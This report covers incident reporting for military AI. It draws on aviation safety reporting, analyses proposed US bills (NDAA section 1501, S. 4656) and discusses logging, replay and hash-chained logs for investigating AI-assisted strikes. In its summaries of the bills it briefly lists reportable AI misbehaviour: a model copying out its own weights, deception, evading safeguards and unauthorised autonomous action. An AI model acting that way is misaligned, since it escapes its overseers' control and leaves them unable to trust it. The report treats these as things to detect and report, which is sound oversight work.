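|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 4,000 | 500 |
| Reports | 12 | 3 |
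| Reports per sortie | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Share of errors that crews report (assumed) | 25% | 75% |
| Actual errors | 48 | 4 |
| Actual errors per sortie | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Model A is now the worse one. If Model B's crews were twice as willing to report as Model A's, the two models would be equally good. We can't tell from the reports alone how willing each group was. The number of reports is also small. Even if crews reported every error and the models had the same error rate, Model B would account for three or more of the 15 reports about 23% of the time.

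Reports are much better at revealing types of failure than at showing how common they are. If one of Model B's three reports describes the model labelling a school bus as a missile launcher, and the images confirm it, the air force knows the model can make this mistake. The air force can then warn every crew the same day, without knowing how often the mistake happens.

The FAA warns that information from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Awareness of the system and motivation to use it vary between groups, and some people file mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that NASA does not verify the reports. Even so, people have often treated the database as statistically valid, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the online aviation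 safety reference SKYbrary.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. ASAP reports from the US Air Force's mobility forces, which fly transport and tanker aircraft, fell from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025. Safety staff did not know why, but suggested fewer flying hours, too much paperwork and a failure to see the programme's value. American charter operators' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for those operators, lists safer flying, the end of winter and lower participation as possible reasons.

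Rates are easier to calculate for fatal accidents, because hardly any go unnoticed and airlines count their departures and flight hours. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that such accidents are too rare to give timely warning about new equipment. The service (NAOMS) was a NASA survey that asked pilots how often they had experienced various safety problems. It did not give reliable rates either. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* found that a significant proportion of the non-zero numerical answers were implausible.

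An armed force could avoid some of these problems by drawing a random sample of sorties for each model and checking every label the model produced on them. The reviewers would need better evidence than the crew had, such as later images of the same place. They could then estimate the true error rate and the share of errors that crews report.

### Which conditions carry over

NASA could act as a neutral recipient of incident reports because it neither regulates nor employs airline pilots. Nobody in a defence ministry has that neutrality, since everyone answers to the same minister. An armed force can partly reproduce it by sending reports to a security-cleared office outside the operational chain of command and forbidding that office to pass on names. The office needs a basis in statute, because a minister can close one that exists only as policy, and Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm staff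 show how quickly that can happen. Removing names would also protect people less than it does in aviation, because a headquarters may have only one targeting analyst on the night shift, whereas an ASRS report could have come from any of thousands of pilots.

The exclusions for accidents and crimes would also cause problems. A pilot can usually tell whether he has had an accident, because someone is badly hurt or the aircraft needs major repairs. But an officer whose strike may have killed civilians doesn't know whether a prosecutor will later call it a crime, and therefore whether his report would stay confidential. A military system could more safely promise protection for near misses, such as bad recommendations that an operator rejected, and leave harmful strikes to the channels for civilian harm and suspected violations.

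Airline crews have an obvious interest in safety because they are on board, whereas an analyst at a screen is in no danger when software picks the wrong house. The analyst still has an interest in avoiding errors that endanger friendly troops or waste a mission, but a much weaker one in avoiding errors that harm foreign civilians. People also report when they are not in danger themselves. In February 2026, controllers filed 266 reports with ASRS and mechanics filed 260, although both groups usually work on the ground. But their mistakes endanger passengers, who can complain, sue and choose another airline. An army cannot recreate that pressure inside a classified system, so it should make reports of possible civilian harm compulsory.

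United's near miss was relevant to TWA because both airlines flew the same approach. Military AI is less uniform. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation on work funded by the Department of War, Turri (2026) notes that AI failures are closely tied to the setting, the data and the parts of the model. Updates and retraining can introduce new faults, so two units may use models with the same name that behave differently. But identical copies of one version share flaws more exactly than two aircraft of the same type do. Turri suggests linking incident reports to registers of AI systems. A classified register of which unit runs which version would largely make up for the lack of uniformity, because a report from one unit could then reach every other unit with the same software.

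Findings from much of this work cannot be made public, but cleared staff can still share them. Most of the people who urgently need a warning about a model are its users, who already have some clearance. A safety office could describe the fault and the conditions that produced it without naming the target or the intelligence source. But the public could not check the findings. Anyone can read an NTSB report and dispute it, and people have searched the ASRS database more than 420,000 times since 2006. If a classified report wrongly blames an analyst for a fault in the model, few people will be able to object.

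Counting uses should be easier for software than for aircraft, because a program can record each use automatically. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a use. Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles in a day and recommends 50 as targets, and crews attack two of them, one wrongly. The error rate is one in 10,000 vehicles examined, one in 50 recommendations or one in two attacks. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem, whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. An armed force can do this counting inside a classified system if it chooses its definitions in advance and keeps to them. Otherwise, a command could pick whichever denominator makes its software look safest.

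The absence of an adversary is the one condition of aviation reporting that armed forces cannot recreate. Weather doesn't change in response to an accident report, but an enemy who learns that a certain tarpaulin hides a missile launcher will use it more often. Civil aviation also faces hijackers and bombers, but it passes those cases to the police and security authorities, so its safety reporting offers little guidance on opponents who study the findings. Enemies also make old error rates less useful, because a model that misidentified 1% of vehicles last month may misidentify 20% after the other side changes its camouflage. Armed forces can limit who sees the findings and retest the model when enemy tactics change, but neither measure stops the enemy from adapting.

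### Whether the analogy misleads

A critic could conclude that aviation is the wrong model. In civil aviation, every death in a crash is a failure, but commanders at war sometimes accept civilian deaths they expect. Under a confidential system without blame, reviewers could treat a possibly unlawful killing as a software problem, which would protect the officer who approved the strike. Aviation's safety record also depends on much more than reports, so an army that copied only the reporting system should not expect the same results. Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards, and an airline may lose customers after a crash.

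Military aviation already runs incident reporting systems under secrecy. US Air Force mobility crews filed 483 ASAP reports in the first eleven months of fiscal year 2025, and the Air Force combines those reports with flight data and observation of crews at work. These programmes show that an organisation can keep secrets and still persuade people to admit mistakes. But transport crews mostly report dangers to themselves, so the programmes are not evidence that people will report errors that endanger only strangers.

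Medicine is a closer comparison on that point. NASA lists health care among the fields that have developed their own reporting systems, and the person who makes a medical mistake is rarely the one who suffers from it. But a hospital knows who its patients are, and their relatives can demand an explanation or sue, while a bombed family may never learn that software recommended the target.

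## Reporting duties proposed for military AI in the United States

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several laws that would make the Pentagon or its suppliers report AI failures. The broadest is section 1501 of the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. It would create one reporting programme for the whole Department of Defense and cover errors that hurt nobody. The main Senate proposals would put reporting duties on the companies that supply the most powerful models. As of 3 December 2026, none of these proposals was law.

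### Status of the bills

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, contains the full text of section 1501. The House passed the bill on 22 July as the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports the vote as 216–212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports it as 219–206. According to MeriTalk, the bill still contained the AI incident programme, with the same scope as in May. MeriTalk's summary does not cover deadlines or protection for people who report. Those details come from the May draft and may have changed before the vote.

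The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 12 June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists this version as S. 4784. On 14 July Democrats blocked debate to protest the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Their leader, Chuck Schumer, also objected to the bill's overall cost.

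By early December some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass an NDAA for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let Congress combine the NDAA with a stopgap bill to extend government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. Thune thought the NDAA could pass in such a package, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). If Congress does not pass the NDAA before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Negotiators can also drop or rewrite section 1501 before the bill passes.

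### What section 1501 would count as an incident

Under section 1501, an event is a "covered AI incident" if an AI system does any of four things:

- it causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- it operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- it materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real operations or in an environment that represents them;
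- it operates in a way that, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have resulted in significant unintended harm.

The word "unintended" keeps lawful attacks on enemy forces out of the count, which the civilian definitions do not do. The clause on mission performance covers cases where software finds nothing all day and a unit abandons its mission. The OECD and the AI Incident Database would both usually leave such cases out.

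The clause on what could have happened covers near misses. For example, if an analyst sees that a supposed missile launcher is a farm lorry and rejects the target, the event counts because an attack was foreseeable and could have killed the farm workers. It counts even though the analyst's check worked as planned. A strict reading of the AI Incident Database's rule would exclude it. The clause matters because no existing American channel would reliably record such an event.

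The word "causes" weakens the definition, because a lawyer could argue that ranking software never causes a death when a person approves each strike. The AI Incident Database avoids this argument by requiring only that a system be "implicated" in the harm. Congress could avoid it by writing "causes or contributes to". The definition also does not mention civilians. A bystander's death is a safety harm in ordinary English, but mentioning civilians explicitly would stop a command from counting only harm to its own side.

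Section 1501 also covers vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable weaknesses or systemic issues in an AI system "or related component" that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. For example, if a test team found a paint pattern that fools the model, it would have something to report before any enemy used the pattern.

### From the report to the repair

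Under the House draft, the Secretary of Defense would have to require "prompt" reporting of every incident and vulnerability, and would appoint an official to receive the reports, look for trends and send out alerts. The draft sets no deadline in hours or days, although the Pentagon's existing rules on friendly fire do. It also does not specify who must report. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could use a protected reporting process, but the Secretary would decide by regulation whether they have a duty to report or only an option.

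The official then sorts each case by whether the whole department, the programme that runs the system or the local unit needs to respond. The severity of the harm does not determine the category. Suppose a vehicle-recognition model used by a single command mislabels a family's car, and a pilot destroys the car, killing the people inside. The official could reasonably treat the deaths as a programme-level matter, since only one programme has software to fix.

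The category of a case determines the required response. For a department-wide case, the official must require a written corrective action plan and a check, before operational use continues, that the plan's measures are in place. For a programme-level case, the official coordinates whatever response, if any, the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on deployment. A local case requires no response from the official. The draft has no emergency waiver for department-wide cases, so an official may be tempted to put a case in a lower category when troops depend on the system.

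Even in the strictest category, the check has to confirm that someone implemented the measures, but not that they worked. If the manufacturer retrains the model on more pictures of lorries, the official could satisfy the rule by confirming that every unit has installed the new version, even if it still mislabels lorries or has started to mislabel buses. Retesting would reveal these errors, but the draft lists it only as one possible response. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that the repair reduced the error without causing new ones.

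The programme must also include a way to get timely access to logs, system data and model information, and to share them when needed for the analysis. It is unclear who would have to hand over what. The clause could help the official obtain a company's data about its model, help the company's engineers see military logs, or both. Access to logs also depends on their existing, and section 1501 does not require anyone to create or keep them.

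From 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would report to Congress every year on the number of reports, how the official sorted them, the main trends and the corrective actions. The main report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex. The unclassified report would probably be the public's only regular view of the programme. But the Secretary would not have to say how often forces used each system, so readers could not work out error rates from the counts.

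### Duties on suppliers

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would put reporting duties into contracts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 2 June 2026. The duties would apply to companies that supply a "frontier" model, defined as a large model that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security, so no company would have to report unless the Secretary designates a model.

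A covered company would have to report four kinds of security event within 72 hours of discovering them. The first is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or unauthorised access to them. This includes a model's own attempts to copy its weights out. The others are foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information, a compromised supply chain, and the poisoning or unauthorised alteration of things such as training data, instructions and safety filters. Contractors already have to report cyber incidents within the same 72 hours.

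The company would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". The bill's examples of such behavior include deception, evasion of safeguards, greater skill at cyberattacks and unauthorised autonomous action. The seven days would start when the company discovers something that the Pentagon's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The Secretary could make other incidents reportable when national security requires timely notice, but the bill sets no deadline for these.

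Reports go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Pentagon then passes them to offices including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security centre. The Secretary has seven days to notify the armed services committees. The clause setting that deadline mistakenly refers to initial reports under subsection (b), which covers guidance, instead of subsection (c), under which companies file their reports.

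Other parts of S. 4656 concern the military's own conduct. Before forces use AI in support of lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon has completed a list of requirements "as appropriate to the application". The list includes realistic tests, a record of known failure modes and logs good enough for an investigation. The Secretary must also identify a person, or a chain of people, accountable for each such use. Those people must have training on the system's limits, the practical ability to stop it and a procedure for passing odd outputs up for review. These requirements would give investigators evidence that section 1501 assumes will exist, but they would not require an analyst who rejects a target suggested by AI to report it to a central office.

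Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a separate bill on human responsibility for military AI. Such rules can support incident reporting by giving investigators a person to question, but they can also discourage reporting if the accountable officer expects to be punished for every software fault.

In October, Gillibrand joined Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. These companies would again have 72 hours to report events such as stolen weights and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and disclose past cases in which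 a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

The $100 million threshold doesn't depend on the Secretary designating a model, so a reluctant Secretary would find it harder to avoid. But it excludes a small firm whose only product is a vehicle-recognition model, even if that model helps to choose targets every day. Banks presents the bill as a defence against insider threats and the theft of American technology, which explains why it is much better suited to reporting stolen model weights than a strike that goes wrong.

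Another House bill, H.R. 10189, went to the House Armed Services Committee on 31 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026).

### Five cases under two definitions

The table applies section 1501 and S. 4656 to five invented cases.

| Case | House bill, section 1501 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Software labels a family's car as a missile launcher, and a pilot destroys it | Yes, as unintended harm, if a recommendation can "cause" a death | Doubtful, even if the Secretary has designated the model |
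| An analyst sees that the supposed launcher is a farm lorry and rejects it | Yes, because significant harm was foreseeable | Doubtful, and the company would rarely find out |
| The model works correctly, but a person failed to update the record of a former barracks, and a strike kills the civilians now living there | Probably, if the "system" includes the database | No, unless someone tampered with the record |
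| A thief copies a model's weights from the company's servers | Unclear, though the weakness that let the thief in may count as a vulnerability | Yes, within 72 hours, if the Secretary has designated the company's model |
| An authorised unit uses vehicle-recognition software to pick out individual people | Possibly, as operation outside approved guardrails | Usually no, unless weak access controls made it possible or the Secretary asks for a report |

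It is doubtful that S. 4656 would require the company to report that its model mistook the family's car for a launcher. Apart from the bill's specific examples, worrying behaviour must pose a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, personnel or systems. Mistaking American trucks for enemy ones plainly fits this definition. For a model that endangers only foreign civilians to fit, someone would have to argue that their deaths damage the operation. The behaviour must also be new to the Pentagon, so a company that had already warned that its model confuses cars with launchers wouldn't have to report a fatal example.

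In the case of the outdated record, it is unclear whether the database counts as part of the AI system. The model did what its makers intended with the information it had, so an engineer could say that the AI did not fail, though this makes no difference to the people in the building. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the House draft uses an existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" but does not define "AI system". If the system includes the database, the strike is an incident. If not, the bad record might still be reportable as a vulnerability under the phrase "related component". Naming input data explicitly would be safer, because a programme that leaves it out would miss errors that no change to the model can fix.

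Theft fits poorly under section 1501 because the thief, not the AI system, causes the harm. The programme is also limited to events that arise from AI systems "within the Department of Defense", which may exclude a company's own servers. S. 4656 does not have these problems with theft.

The clause on guardrails leaves unclear whether misuse must be reported, because misuse involves both the software and its user. If the software is approved only for vehicles and a unit uses it to find people, it "operates outside approved guardrails". But a commander could reply that the software operated normally and his staff were at fault. The case would then go to an inspector general, and the AI office might never learn that the software made the misuse easy. Congress could prevent this by adding "or a person uses it" to the clause.

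### What a supplier can see on a classified network

When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it can usually record what users ask and how the model answers. It can look for signs of misuse, reproduce errors and change the model. A classified military network is separate from the public internet, and records of how people use a model there may be secret. The company still knows how it trained the model, how the model did in the company's tests and whether anyone broke into the company's offices. To learn what happens inside the network, it depends on its contract, staff with the right clearances and what the military chooses to pass on.

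A supplier's duty to report works well for theft and poisoning on the supplier's premises, but poorly for errors in a headquarters. Suppose a planner asks a language model to estimate the civilian harm from a strike, and the model gives a figure that is far too low. The error is in a classified conversation, so the company can't start investigating until someone tells it. Under S. 4656, the company has seven days to report from when it discovers the problem. Its report must assess the effect on the Pentagon's missions "to the extent known", and it may know nothing about the mission. The bill's reporting section also does not require disclosure that would conflict with the protection of classified information.

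Many models also reach the military inside another company's product. The company that trained the language model may have no cleared engineers at the site, even if the company that builds the targeting software does. Section 1501 would let subcontractors at any tier use its protected process. S. 4656 covers whoever "develops or provides" a frontier model to the Pentagon under a contract, but it is unclear whether that includes a developer whose only agreement is with the software company.

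The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the model Claude, shows that a company's usage rules are a poor guide to how its AI is actually used. According to Vincent, tensions grew in early 2026, largely over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It left Anthropic out, and the dispute was still going on in October. Yet US forces reportedly used Claude during the war with Iran.

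The public accounts do not establish what Anthropic could see of that use. The dispute was about what the military may do with a model, which is a separate question from what the supplier can observe. The two are connected in practice, because a company's refusal to allow a use means little if it cannot find out whether the customer has complied. The phrase "lawful operational use" leaves the limit to the law, but a supplier would still need to know about a use to judge whether it was lawful.

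One remedy is for the military to send the company a reduced record of each incident. The record would omit the target, the place and the source of the intelligence, but include the model version, the type of error and an invented input that reproduces it. Sometimes this won't be enough, because the error may depend on the details the military removed. In those cases, the contract should let a few of the company's engineers with security clearances examine the original record inside the classified network. The logs clause in section 1501 is broad enough to allow both arrangements but requires neither.

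### Objections

The number of reports could be very large. If a targeting system made five dangerous recommendations a day and analysts rejected all of them, one unit would produce 1,825 reports a year. A hundred units would produce 182,500, more than NASA's aviation reporting system now receives. The bill would also bring in new models faster, since section 1512 sets a goal of making them available within 30 days of public release. Analysts who have to fill in a form for every rejected target may stop reporting or, worse, accept dangerous recommendations to avoid the paperwork.

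This argument supports automatic reporting more than it weakens the case for the programme. The software can record each rejection, the analyst can choose a reason from a short list, and the central office can group similar cases. NASA's costs come to roughly $24 per report. Military reports would cost more because engineers with security clearances would have to examine some of them, but NASA's figure suggests that the first reading need not be expensive.

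The burden on companies is mostly duplicate reporting. If both Senate bills passed, a supplier might have to report the same theft under each bill and again under the existing cyber rules. S. 4656 leaves other reporting duties in place, and the company would only have to state whether it has told another federal department or agency. A single form that satisfied every rule would remove most of this work without losing any information.

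Vague terms are a more serious problem. "Prompt", "significant", "materially" and "guardrails" all leave room for a unit to decide that its own error doesn't count. Some vagueness is useful, since a precise list written in 2026 would soon miss new kinds of failure. S. 4656 handles this better than the House bill, because it would require the Pentagon to give companies guidance within 90 days, with examples of reportable incidents. Section 1501 has no such requirement, but its official could still publish examples, and the five cases in the table would be a reasonable start.

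The protection for people who report is also weak. Section 1501 calls for "non-punitive reporting" and forbids the department to retaliate against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". Because of the word "alone", a commander who gives an analyst a bad evaluation after she reports an error can say that he also disliked her attitude, and she may have trouble proving that the report was his only reason. The clause restrains only the department, so it does not stop a software company from dismissing an engineer who reports its product. The draft does not expressly require anyone to hide the reporter's name, and it does not waive punishment for people who report their own honest mistakes, as the FAA does for pilots who meet its conditions.

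Existing law already protects service members who report violations of law or specific dangers to public safety, and a separate federal law protects contractors' employees who disclose similar matters. But an analyst who reports that a model seems less reliable than it was last month may not be alleging a violation or a specific danger. Deleting the word "alone" would help her, as would a rule that keeps names from her commander. S. 4656 has no clause on retaliation, which is a serious omission because a company can report only what its engineers are willing to tell it.

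Finally, suppliers might hold back their best models. A company that has to disclose its security arrangements, its models' past misbehaviour and any new capability for cyberattack may decide that military work is not worth the risk, and either refuse to sell or offer only an older model. The companies have strong reasons to stay, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four of them were worth up to $200 million each, and S. 4656 would require procedures to protect trade secrets. The eight agreements of May 2026 show that large suppliers want the work, but those companies signed before any of these duties existed. The one well-known break with a supplier, Anthropic, came from restrictions on use, not from a duty to report.

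Rather than leave, companies are more likely to look less hard for problems. The deadlines in S. 4656 start when a problem is discovered, so a company that tests its model thoroughly will have more to report than a competitor that doesn't. If the Pentagon treats a high number of reports as a sign of a bad product, it will reward the careless company. It could avoid this by running the same tests itself on every supplier's model and comparing the results with each company's reports.

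## Logs and other evidence

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The crew mistook the plane, which had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, for an F-14 fighter. Several of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded it climbing the whole way.

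### What the Vincennes tapes settled

Aegis, the ship's combat system, saved its radar and computer data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them, copied them and extracted the aircraft's position second by second. The laboratory could also reconstruct many of the crew's button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty combined this data with testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The table compares what the crew reported that day with what the ship's computers recorded.

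| | Ship's report | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 13,500 feet at impact, after a continuous climb |
| Speed | 445 knots | 383 knots |
| Identification signal | Included a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s | Only the code that the airport's control tower had assigned |

The recordings helped explain two of the errors. One crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its true altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the airliner, but the equipment was still picking up signals from around the airport. To discover this, investigators needed to know what the operator had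 pressed and when, in addition to the radar data.

The tapes also corrected the official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Those figures match the ship's mistaken report.

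The tapes did not show why trained sailors had reported a descent. Fogarty thought one operator might have called out the falling range, which others took for altitude, or might have confused the two numbers on his display. Navy doctors suggested that stress had led the operator to fit the data to the attack he expected, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, found this the most reasonable explanation. Crowe concluded that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

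Investigators knew least about the most senior people, because they could not extract data from the display system and so had no record of what the captain, Will Rogers, and two of his senior officers did at their consoles. Crist had to rely on testimony when he criticised Rogers's air-defence adviser for not checking the altitude on the console in front of him. No recording could establish how much the false altitude influenced Rogers, either. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have made a difference.

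Aegis was not a machine-learning system, so Fogarty did not have to ask how a trained model had reached its output. An investigator of an AI-assisted strike needs all the evidence Fogarty had, plus the console data he was missing and a record of the model.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose software identifies a building as a barracks, an analyst approves it as a target, and a strike kills a family living there. Investigators need at least eight kinds of evidence.

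| Evidence | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the system received them | Did the model misread good data, or correctly read bad data? |
| Source and age of each input | Who supplied the wrong information, and was it already out of date? |
| Model and software version | Did a recent update cause the error, and which other units have the same version? |
| Settings, instructions and permissions | Had someone lowered the confidence threshold or gone beyond the approved use? |
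| Output, with its confidence score | What did the system recommend, and how uncertain was it? |
| What the screen showed | Could the analyst see that uncertainty? |
| What the operator did, with times | Did she open the evidence before approving the target? |
| Messages between people, units and programs | Did anyone have doubts, and did they reach the person who decided? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar list for civilian AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. It recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, because a faulty filter or piece of connecting code can cause an incident even if the model works properly.

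For each input, investigators need to know when someone collected the information, when anyone last confirmed it and when the system read it. If the log records only when the system read the input, a six-year-old record looks as recent as a photograph taken that morning.

A hash identifies a model more reliably than a version name, which can mislead. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes hashing a system's software so that inspectors can later check whether anyone has changed it. An investigator can use the same method to confirm which model was running at the time of a strike.

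The uses of a system change over time, so investigators need a record of the permissions that applied on the day of an incident to decide whether a use was misuse. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note that operators' own experiments extended Project Maven from video analysis to targeting. They argue that designers should make such systems auditable from the start, though section 1501 of the House defence bill would not require anyone to create logs.

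Data in the system may never reach the person making the decision. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time, so the correct altitude was available only on smaller console displays. For every decision, a log should therefore include a screenshot of what the decision-maker saw, or enough information to reconstruct it.

Reviewers also need to interpret logged times carefully. If the analyst approved the building four seconds after it appeared on her display, she can hardly have watched the video. If she took four minutes, she had time to watch it but may not have done so. If the display's clock runs ten seconds ahead of the clock that times her approvals, the log can show her approval as coming before the building appeared.

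Messages can show where a warning failed to get through. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, two crew members on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, recalled identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight. One said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Other forces may hold evidence too. A British warship, HMS Beaver, supplied recordings of the radio warnings to the airliner. The Americans had to ask Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's black box and access to the wreckage.

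### Why a replay may give a different answer

In a replay, investigators run the same model on the same inputs and compare the result with the log. If the model classifies the building as a barracks again, they can change one input at a time and see what difference it makes, but they can't learn from a replay why the analyst agreed.

Random sampling is the best-known obstacle to replaying an incident. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Suppose that at the decisive point the model gave "warehouse" a probability of 70% and "barracks" 30%, and drew "barracks". A single replay would repeat the error only 30% of the time, and ten replays would all miss it about 3% of the time. A replay that doesn't reproduce the error is therefore weak evidence that the log is false.

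Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that these draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. If the log includes that state, along with the exact model, input and settings, investigators can often reproduce the original answer. If it doesn't, they should run the model many times. The share of wrong answers is an estimate of how often the model would repeat the mistake under the same conditions, which is more useful for prevention than reproducing the original answer.

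Even without sampling, results can differ slightly because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of such additions inside a language model can depend on how busy the server is. Experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) suggested that a model's probabilities vary more when more processors share the work, and they varied slightly more on one type of processor than on another. These differences are usually tiny, but if the threshold for recommending a target is 0.9, a building whose score drops from 0.9001 to 0.8999 is no longer recommended.

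According to *DiFR*, engineers can get identical results if they use suitable software and keep the model, software and device the same. An armed force would therefore have to archive each version of the model it has used, along with the supporting software and some of the old hardware. This is harder if the supplier runs the model as a service, because the customer may not control or even see changes to the supplier's servers.

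Live data can make a replay misleading. Suppose someone corrects the record of the former barracks the day after the strike. If the replay queries the database again, the model gives the right answer, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the fault was elsewhere. They need the record as the software received it, which is why Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots or recorded results.

These problems get worse when several agents work together. One agent might summarise intercepted messages, another search for images and a third rank targets. If the summary changes slightly on a rerun, the second agent may look for a different vehicle, and the third would then rank targets using different evidence. If each of 20 steps had an independent 95% chance of producing the same result again, the whole sequence would repeat only about 36% of the time. Investigators can replay one agent at a time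 if the log holds every message in order. This tests each agent's part, but not how likely the group is to make the same mistake again.

### Making tampering detectable

Someone with a reason to hide an error may alter the log, and a hash chain makes this detectable. The system calculates a hash for each record from that record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the record at position i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0.

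Suppose a log has four records: the software recommends the building, it displays a warning that the information is six years old, the analyst approves the target, and the pilot drops the bomb. If someone later deletes the warning text, the second record's hash, h_2, changes. Because h_3 is calculated partly from h_2, and h_4 partly from h_3, they change too. An investigator who has the original h_4 can recalculate the chain and see that the new value doesn't match.

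The original h_4 must come from somewhere the culprit can't reach. A person who controls the whole log can change the second record, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain with no visible fault. They can also cut off the last records, because a shorter chain is still valid. To expose such changes, the system can regularly send the latest hash to a separate office. If it does this once a minute, only the records since the last transmission can be changed undetected. A typical hash takes up 32 bytes, so even one per second for six hours adds up to only about 0.7 MB.

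If an enemy feeds a sensor a false signal, or the software never logs a warning, a hash chain preserves the false or incomplete record. It cannot stop anyone from destroying the log or switching it off, although the missing hashes would reveal a gap. It does not identify who changed a record or restore the original text, so investigators also need a protected copy of the log.

### Storage, bandwidth and destroyed munitions

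A sensor that records 10 MB per second produces 216 GB on a six-hour flight. Twenty such flights a day would produce 4.32 TB, and keeping all of it for 30 days would take about 130 TB. An air base can store that much, but a drone often can't transmit its recordings. Sending the recording of a single flight over a one-megabit-per-second link would take 20 days.

The drone should therefore first send a small record of each recommendation, with a cropped image, the label and confidence score, the software version, the settings and the operator's response. At 200 KB each, 50 records total 10 MB and take 80 seconds to send over the same link. The full recording can wait until the drone lands. If the drone can't store all of it, it can keep the three minutes around each recommendation, at 1.8 GB each, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers need the sample to study missed targets, because a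 target that the software never detects doesn't trigger a recording.

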